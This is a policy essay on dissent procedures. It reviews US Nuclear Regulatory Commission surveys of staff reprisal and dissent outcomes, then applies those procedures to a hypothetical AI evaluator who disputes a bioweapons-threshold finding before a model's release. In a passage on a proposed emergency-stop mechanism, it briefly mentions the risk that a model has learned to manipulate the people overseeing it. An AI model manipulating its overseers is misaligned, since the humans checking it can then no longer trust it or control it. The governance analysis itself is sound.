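The NRC has surveyed its staff about dissent for decades. In 1994, 25 percent of respondents thought the climate for using the DPO process was favourable, 40 percent did not, and 33 percent had no opinion. The Inspector General began regular surveys of the agency's safety culture in 1998. Most of the results are in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), which contains an Office of Enforcement study of reprisal and chilling effect at the agency.

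| What staff agreed with | Earlier survey | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC most of the time | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| People can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| Managers actively try to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |
| I would be willing to use the dissent programs | 69% (2012) | About 62% |
| I have heard in the past year of someone who met a negative reaction for a differing view | – | 20% |

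Staff clearly felt safer in 2015 than around 2000, but the first two measures had not changed significantly since 2009, and the next two had got worse. The response rate also fell, from 87 percent in 2009 to 70 percent in 2015. The study suggests this may be because staff were unhappy with what management had done about earlier surveys.

In 2015, about 15 percent of respondents said they would not use the programs, and 82 percent of those, or about 12 percent of all respondents, gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. The true share is probably higher, because the Inspector General did not ask undecided respondents, roughly a quarter of the total, why they were hesitant.

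The study reports that about a third of staff in 2015 thought the programs harmed careers, compared with nearly a fifth in 2012. This figure is hard to believe. The survey asked staff whether they agreed that each program "has no negative effect on career development". The study may have counted people who agreed as people who disagreed, which is an easy mistake with a negative statement.

The NRC kept the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio shut until 2004, partly because it was not satisfied with the owner's safety culture. David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, pointed out in *Chillin’ at the NRC* (2015) that 70 percent of the plant's workers had felt free to raise concerns with management, about the same as the 69 percent of NRC staff who were willing to use the agency's dissent programs in 2012.

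The complaint that the NRC held a plant to a standard it did not apply to itself is fair, but the two surveys used different questions. Someone willing to raise concerns with a manager may still not want to start a formal case, so the NRC's 69 percent is probably the better result. Lochbaum also wrote that 39 in 100 NRC workers did not believe they could take the truth up the chain of command, but that figure includes everyone who was unsure.

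In a separate government-wide survey in 2017, 1,666 of the 2,403 NRC employees who answered, or 69 percent, believed they could raise concerns or different opinions without negative consequences, up from 65 percent the year before. But the response rate also rose, from 62 to 76 percent, so some of the improvement may come from different people answering. Among staff who left the agency between January 2014 and March 2017 and filled in an exit survey, 7 percent named fear of reprisal as one reason.

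The biggest gap is that none of the all-staff surveys up to 2017 included a question about whether respondents had themselves suffered reprisal for raising a concern. Twenty percent of staff had heard of a case, but they could all have heard of the same one.

### Surveys of people who had filed

The Office of Enforcement also surveyed people who had used the programs, once for cases closed by the end of 2013 and again for cases closed from 2014 to 2016. According to POGO, 75 percent of the non-concurrence filers who answered the 2013 survey said their performance ratings had suffered, and every DPO filer who answered in 2016 reported some negative consequence.

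The NRC blacked out these percentages, and the number of people behind them, when it released the study, arguing that the groups were so small that the figures might identify someone. Lochbaum had already obtained the page on DPO filers from a confidential source. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) worked out from results like 11 and 22 percent that about nine people had answered in 2013. Every result for 2016 was either 0 or 100 percent, so there may have been only one respondent.

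POGO's "100%" could therefore represent one unhappy person. The same problem affects a result favorable to the agency. In 2013, 89 percent of DPO filers, probably eight out of nine people, thought the panel had reviewed their issues in good time.

The study warned against generalising from these surveys. It also gathered complaints of reprisal from several NRC offices and the staff union, and found apparently five in three years. That number is as ambiguous as the number of dissents, because nobody collected the complaints centrally, one complaint could appear in two offices' totals, and people afraid of reprisal may be just as afraid to report it.

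Overall, the study found that the data did not show reprisal to be pervasive, but that fear of it might be stopping staff from speaking. Lochbaum went further, saying that the NRC had a "chilled work environment". He was right by the agency's definition, which requires only that several people think managers discourage or punish concerns, but many large organisations would probably meet that definition too.

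### The agency's response

Renee Pedersen, who had managed both dissent programs for years, wrote the study. She retired in January 2018, the month it circulated inside the agency. In June the executive director accepted seven of its nine suggestions, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, from early 2019.

The accepted suggestions did not include an annual award for encouraging people to speak up or a panel to check proposed personnel actions for signs of retaliation before managers took them. The panel matters more because it was the only suggestion designed to prevent a particular act of retaliation. The agency instead planned a neutral fact-finding process for complaints. It later put its personnel office in charge of this process, as POGO reported, although that office may have helped carry out the action an employee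 is complaining about.

Several of the tasks the agency listed as complete were small. One was to propose questions about reprisal for the Inspector General's next survey, which was delayed from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2020. Another was to review the existing surveys. The managers who did this found "neutral to slightly positive trends" in willingness to use the programs and recommended nothing more.

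Harrison's improvement project was more ambitious. It started in March 2018, and the executive director was due to assign the resulting work in April 2019. Her team gathered more than 400 concerns from earlier assessments and from interviews with staff, managers, power companies and the Union of Concerned Scientists. People who had filed cases mostly worried about whether the programs worked, while the managers who decided cases mostly worried about how much effort they took.

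Harrison described two failures the agency had to avoid. In one, an employee never raises a view that ought to change a decision. In the other, the employee raises it and the process wrongly rejects it. This framing is useful for measurement because a count of filings can't reveal either failure.

Harrison's team checked the 400 concerns against the agency's case-tracking systems but could confirm only those about delay, because the systems held no data relevant to the others. NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration were no better off, since their only measures were questions in staff surveys. Harrison suggested judging each case by how well the participants had kept to the agency's values. That might reveal that a manager was rude, but it could miss a wrong decision by a manager who was polite.

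POGO counted 20 recommendations and reported that the NRC planned to carry out all of them and had finished 12 by 2020. The recommendations included letting managers use smaller panels, or none, for less important cases, and making the outcome of every case more visible. The Food and Drug Administration had improved its survey results by making differing opinions much more visible.

### Outcomes

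The most basic outcome to measure is whether a dissent changed anything. The NRC does not seem to have a regular figure for this. The closest is the 2002 review's finding that two of 47 filings had improved a decision, which was probably a minimum. POGO thought that changed or clarified policies were "not uncommon" results but gave no percentage. POGO's best example is from 2019, when an NRC employee's DPO about reactor fuel was unsuccessful at first but led to several changes on appeal. Counting that case as either a win or a loss would be misleading.

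The data on how long dissents take to resolve is much better. Most DPOs between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a goal of 120. At NASA, the manager of the Johnson Space Center's flight safety office helped with two dissents that took between four and seven months, partly because it was hard to get everyone into the same room.

Non-concurrences at the NRC used to take 59 business days, but since March 2026 the target has been 11 to 15, Nuclear News reported. For DPOs the target is 11 to 21 business days, down from 135. King said the agency would save time by ranking each issue by safety significance, not repeating earlier reviews, and freeing the assigned staff from other work.

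In two trials, the new process took an average of 7.5 business days. Both cases were non-concurrences, so they don't show that just over four weeks is enough for a DPO like Peck's, which took 302 days to reach a first decision. King said the reviews would be just as thorough. Processing times can't confirm this, because a program that rejected every dissent within a week would also be fast. The NRC could test the claim by publishing how often dissents change a decision, and how often filers appeal, before and after the reform.

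Evidence about filers' later careers is mostly anecdotal. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three DPOs, wrote in 2017 that managers had kept him out of working groups on subjects where he was the agency's expert. He retired the next year. At the State Department, an employment board found in 1978 that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer, for using the Dissent Channel, and had pushed him into retirement. The ambassador kept his post for another three years. A 2013 message from David Holmes, a diplomat, helped change how the department organised its work on Afghanistan and Pakistan, and he won an award from the foreign service's professional association.

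These cases show that retaliation has happened and that some dissenters are admired, but not which is more common. POGO relied on public records and on former officials who were willing to talk, and people with a grievance or an award are easier to find than people whose filing did not affect their careers.

The NRC could do much better by using its personnel records to compare how often filers are promoted with how often colleagues of the same grade, office and earlier ratings are. Its averages imply about 160 filings from 2010 to 2018. Even allowing for people who filed twice, that is probably enough to detect whether filers were promoted half as often.

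### What AI companies reported about their policies

AI developers publish far less than the NRC. The widest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The institute had seven experts grade nine companies, and it sent the companies a survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned it, but xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not.

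The companies reported on themselves, and some of their answers are weaker than they first appear. One company chose "Full" to describe its protection for staff who take concerns outside the company. That option covered journalists and civil-society groups as well as regulators, but the company's note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws. In another answer, a company promised to acknowledge a report within seven days and give updates within 30, but set no deadline for a decision. Two companies specified penalties for people who retaliate, but did not claim to have a detailed procedure for investigating retaliation or specific remedies for the victim.

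A company can also have a good policy and treat dissenters badly. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The index tries to account for this by looking at each company's track record as well as its policy, but its evidence stops at June 3, 2026, four months before OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public.

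These answers describe rules for people who report wrongdoing. A company could answer every question perfectly even if no employee had ever used its reporting channel, or if employees had no way to challenge an honest but mistaken safety determination.

### Figures a developer could publish

An AI developer could publish six figures each year without naming anyone:

1. The number of safety determinations it made, and the number of staff who reviewed the evidence for them.
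2. The share of those reviewers who seriously disagreed with a determination, the share of those who put it in writing, and the main reasons the others gave for not doing so. This should come from an anonymous survey, published with its questions and response rate.
3. The number of written objections and of people who signed them, including any they later withdrew.
4. How many objections changed the decision, changed the safeguards or the published reasoning, led to further tests, or changed nothing.
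5. The typical and longest times to a written answer, and how many answers came before the model's release.
6. How the ratings, promotions and departures of people who objected compare with those of similar colleagues.

The second figure would distinguish Alder from Birch. The fourth should remain open to revision for a year or two, because later tests may prove an overruled objector right.

Small numbers are the main difficulty. If a developer reports one objection about biology and has four biologists, colleagues will be able to work out who made it. The developer could combine several years, report "fewer than five" instead of an exact number, and leave out the subject. The career comparison might need five years of data before it was worth publishing. In the meantime, an outside auditor could check all the figures against the files, including the small numbers withheld from the public.

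The developer should not set targets for the number of objections. A manager whose bonus depended on keeping the number low would soon find ways to discourage objections, and a manager who needed more could ask a friend to file a harmless one.

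## Applying the agency procedures to an AI model release

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, an evaluator at an AI developer, helped test whether a new model could assist with biological weapons. She thinks the model has crossed the company's threshold. Her managers' draft report concludes that it has not, and the company plans to release the model in two weeks.

The threshold resembles the higher of the two biological and chemical weapons thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model to develop a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19 without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

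Ruth's company gave ten teams of young biologists two days to plan a harmless stand-in project with the model's help. The testers had decided in advance that five workable plans would count as crossing the threshold, and specialists judged four workable. Ruth argues that two days was too short, because a real team would have months. Nobody has broken a rule, so a noncompliance report would not help her.

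### The case under three procedures

The table shows what would happen if the company copied each agency's procedure.

| | Non-concurrence | DPO | Formal Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would answer Ruth? | Normally the manager above the person signing the report | The head of the department that issued the report, after a panel's review | Each level of management in turn, up to the chief executive |
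| Would the release wait? | Only if it depends on the report | No | Not normally |
| What would the board see? | Her form, if the report goes to the board | A summary once the case closes | Nothing, unless the company adds the board as a last step |
| What would a regulator see? | Nothing automatically | Possibly a notice, if the dispute affects a pending case | Nothing automatically |
| What would the public see? | Her form, if she asks and managers agree | The case file, on the same terms | Nothing |

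Ruth could file a non-concurrence as soon as the draft circulated, because she had contributed to it. But the rule about who answers an objection works badly at the top of an organisation. When the NRC's executive director signs a document, nobody on the staff ranks higher, so the head of the lead office, who works for the director, normally answers it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve every risk report. A developer organised the same way would need a board member to answer Ruth if it wanted someone senior to the people she disagreed with.

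The company would also have to change what the procedure holds back. The NRC holds back a document, and that is often sufficient because issuing the document puts the decision into effect. An AI developer can release a model before it publishes a risk report, and its staff may already be using the model. The rule would therefore have to stop the release itself until someone had answered Ruth.

A DPO would come too late for that, because it can only challenge a position in a signed and dated document. If Ruth won three months after the release, the company could add safeguards to a model running on its own servers, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

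The DPO program does have some useful rules about telling the agency's leaders about dissent. The NRC sends the commissioners' assistants a summary of each closed case that it does not publish, and papers for the commissioners should include "any significant differing opinions". If a dispute bears on a case before the agency's licensing judges, the decision-maker and the lawyers must consider notifying the judges. A developer could similarly consider telling a regulator when a dissent affects something the developer has filed.

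Under NASA's procedure, Ruth and the head of testing would write a joint statement saying that they agree four of ten teams succeeded in two days, but disagree about whether two days was long enough. This would greatly help a busy chief executive. The company could still release the model "at risk" before the disagreement was resolved. To get a quick hearing, Ruth would need a senior researcher to request one for her, as the head of a NASA center can.

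Non-concurrence suits Ruth's case best, because it reaches the decision-makers before the release. NASA's joint statement would be a good addition to it.

### Forty-two weeks and a three-month cycle

The NRC's 2023 goals allow 135 business days for a DPO and 77 for an appeal, a total of 212 business days, or about 42 weeks. An employee also has 15 business days to file the appeal, which brings the total to about 45 weeks.

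Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months (roughly 13 to 26 weeks). A developer on that schedule would publish at least one more report, and perhaps three, before Ruth had a final answer. Even the first decision could take 27 weeks, longer than the longest gap between reports.

The NRC has since cut its target for a DPO to between 11 and 21 business days, but the older goals are still useful because they show the time allowed for each step. The table compares them with a hypothetical fast version for an AI developer.

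| Step | NRC goal, 2023 (business days) | Fast version | What the company would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and attempt to settle | 20 | 1 | Most of the chance to settle informally |
| Forming the panel | 10 | 0, with a standing panel | Ruth's say in who sits on it, and perhaps the right expertise |
| Panel report | 75 | 10 | Time for new tests |
| Decision | 30 | 2 | Time to question the panel's report |
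| Filing an appeal | 15 | 2 | Time for Ruth to study the decision |
| Appeal | 77 | 5 | A thorough second review |
| **Total** | **227** | **20** | |

Ruth would get a first decision after 13 business days and a final one, on appeal, after 20. The company planned to release the model in ten business days, so waiting for the first decision would delay the release by three business days, and waiting for the final one by ten.

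The panel's work would suffer most. In ten days, three experts could read the test records and interview the testers, but they could not repeat the exercise, which takes teams a month. They could decide whether the evidence supported the draft's conclusion, but probably not whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The company could release the model with stronger safeguards while it ran the longer exercise. For models past the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous requests, to more kinds of use. Ruth's company could do the same from the first day and relax the filters later if the new results supported the draft. Some legitimate biologists would get unnecessary refusals for several weeks, which seems a minor drawback. But this would not help if Ruth also thought the safeguards were too weak.

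An agreement like this might also end the dispute early. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommends that the NRC develop "off-ramps" that settle DPOs without escalation. If the head of testing accepted the longer exercise and the extra filters, Ruth could withdraw her objection before a panel met. The company should still keep her form, because the next team to design such a test would want to know why the time limit changed.

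### Where the comparison breaks down

Borrowing from older industries is common in AI safety. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. But an AI developer differs from the NRC and NASA in at least five ways that affect Ruth's case.

**The company is judging its own product.** The NRC's engineers mostly disagree about reactors that other organizations own. Ruth's company loses revenue for every week the model is delayed, a loss the NRC does not face when a reactor starts late. NASA is a closer match because it judges its own missions under schedule pressure, and its procedure was a response to two accidents in which that pressure played a part.

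A company can partly make up for this by getting an answer from someone outside it. Anthropic's policy already lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a single section of a risk report. If the trustees saw an objection like Ruth's, they could request an independent review of the biology section alone.

**Nobody at Ruth's company has independent technical authority.** Her salary, her promotion and the computing time for her tests probably all depend on the leaders who want to release the model. The company could give a senior biologist a post like those of NASA's technical authorities, with a budget set by the board, and require that person's agreement before accepting a serious biological risk. The product's managers could still make the decision. In its governance handbook, NASA (2023) keeps program managers "ultimately responsible" for safety and success even though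 technical authorities oversee them.

The main difficulty is filling the post, which needs someone who understands both biological weapons and AI models. The few people who do may already work on the tests.

**Much of the evidence is secret.** Ruth's best argument might be a detailed account of what the model got right, but that account could help someone build a weapon. Her company therefore can't post her whole form on an internal website, the way the NRC posts closed DPO files. The NRC partly solves this problem by marking and restricting forms that contain classified or security information. Ruth could put the dangerous details in an annex for a few cleared readers and write the rest for a wider audience.

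Trade secrets are harder to deal with because managers can use them as an excuse to withhold information. Anthropic's policy limits this a little by requiring the company to disclose each redaction in a public risk report and try to give a brief reason. A company could follow the same rule for dissents, so that readers would at least know when it had withheld one.

**Staff own shares.** Suppose Ruth holds $1 million in company stock. If news of a delay cut the share price by 5 percent, she would lose $50,000. If she left or were dismissed this year, she would lose half her stock, worth $500,000. Members of an internal panel would have similar interests. Federal ethics rules restrict NRC employees' ownership of shares in the nuclear industry, so a DPO panel rarely has this problem.

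Ruth's objection is more credible because she owns shares and is arguing against her own financial interest. Her colleagues also own shares, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the model is safe. Putting at least one person without shares on the panel would help.

There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. When Michael Peck challenged the NRC over Diablo Canyon, both sides could refer to the same figures for how strongly the ground might shake. Anthropic, by contrast, acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its higher biological threshold also requires a comparison with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023, which is difficult to test directly.

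Ruth's company has a number, but it is a weak one. If four of ten teams succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 12 to 74 percent. The company's mark of 50 percent is well inside that range, so the result would not settle the question even if two days had been the right limit.

A panel could still ask both sides what result would change their minds. Ruth might accept the draft if no more than four of 20 teams succeeded in a month, and the head of testing might accept her view if 12 did. They would then have a test to run, and a later reader could check whether anyone ran it.

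### Objections to keeping a written record

Company lawyers would worry that if someone used the model in an attack, the victims would sue and ask for Ruth's form, which would show that she had warned the company. But she would probably have made the same argument in emails and chat messages, which a court can also order the company to hand over. The form at least lets the company show its answer beside her warning. That helps a company with good answers, but the form is a liability for one that overrules its experts without giving reasons. The legal risk may push such a company to answer them properly.

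A file of objections is also a likely target for leaks because it collects the most damaging criticism of the company in one place. Restricting access and separating out the dangerous details would reduce the harm. Leaks also happen without such a file. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources. People who get a serious answer to their objections may be less inclined to call a reporter, though some still will if the answer is no.

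The procedure would sometimes slow a release, and sometimes the objector would be wrong. In Ruth's case the delay is between three days and two weeks, during which a competitor might release a similar model with weaker safeguards. A company can limit delays by accepting formal objections only to safety determinations and by setting deadlines. Having no procedure can cause delays too. Hyde and colleagues warn of disputes at NASA in which the threat of a filing holds up decisions. A deadline for filing would force people to object or drop the matter.

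Some employees might object only for show, to protect themselves from blame or to impress people outside the company. Asking for a specific alternative, as the NRC's forms do, discourages this. Ruth would have to write that she wanted a month-long exercise with more teams, which is harder than writing that she was concerned. Managers can also follow the procedure only for show, advertising it to regulators while sending every objector the same two paragraphs, so someone outside management should occasionally read the managers' replies.

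The loss of candour is probably the hardest criticism to answer. If Ruth's notes might become public, she may leave out a half-formed suspicion worth investigating, and the head of testing may write a defence for reporters instead of admitting that the time limit was a guess. The best solution is to keep working notes separate from the formal objection. Staff could argue freely in drafts and meetings, and only the signed objection and the answer to it would be considered for publication. Staff would still be somewhat guarded, because a court can order the company to hand over the notes.

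### What to publish

The company could publish names and reasons, reasons without names, or only the number of objections.

| What the company publishes | What readers would learn about Ruth's case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Names and reasons | Ruth, who helped to run the tests, thinks two days was too short | Reporters and future employers can find her |
| Reasons without names | One evaluator thinks two days was too short, and the company explains why it disagrees | Colleagues may still guess who it was |
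| Counts only | One of 12 reviewers objected | Nobody outside can tell whether the objection was serious |

Names help readers judge an objector's expertise, and some objectors will want the credit. But if the company published every name, people with families to support or visas to renew might not file a dissent at all. Each objector should be able to choose whether to sign.

Counts are easy to publish and reveal almost nothing secret. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) recommends that AI companies track how many internal whistleblowing reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often retaliation follows and how satisfied the reporters are, and encourages them to publish the results. A company could produce the same figures for dissents. They would show whether people used the procedure but would not help anyone check the finding about Ruth's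 model.

Publishing the reasons for a dissent without the dissenter's name seems the best default. Ruth's company could write: "One person who worked on the biology tests believes the two-day limit hid the model's real ability. We disagree, but we have added safeguards and will repeat the exercise over a month." An outside biologist could assess that objection without learning anything dangerous. If this revealed too much, the company could publish only the number of dissents and send the reasons to a regulator. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly recommends giving the public summaries of information about internal governance, and giving regulators and trusted outsiders the sensitive details.

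### Existing proposals

The proposal closest to the NRC's model is for a government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking. Under its proposal, technical staff and contractors could file dissents through a representative who kept their names private. Members of an internal audit team might review each case, and the dissenter could appeal.

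Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes an emergency stop. Any technical employee could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The idea is partly inspired by the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to stop a production line. Because someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, Hastings-Woodhouse describes a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

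A company would find the dissent channel easier to copy than the emergency stop because, unlike a single government project, it would have domestic competitors to worry about. Ruth doesn't need an emergency stop anyway, because she has two weeks and her concern is about the release, not the training.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team to check whether a developer's risk management works. He warns that the team would add friction, that senior managers could capture it, and that its value depends on whether its members can spot bad practices. Auditors could confirm that someone had answered Ruth within the deadline, but they would need a biologist to judge the quality of the answer.

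Anthropic has proposed that large developers be required to describe how employees can raise concerns about the "content and implementation" of their safety frameworks. Concerns about "content" would include an employee's belief that a threshold is in the wrong place, but the reporting process in Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy covers only noncompliance.

AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies began in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories. When Anthropic published its noncompliance policy that December, it also committed to monitoring how well the policy worked. By AIWI's count, four of the six major AI companies still had not published theirs.

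The most recent request from staff is *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked for open debate and "well-defined internal procedures" for safety work, and wrote that after their dismissal everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals. An evaluator in Ruth's position would need such procedures to specify who had to answer her, and by when.
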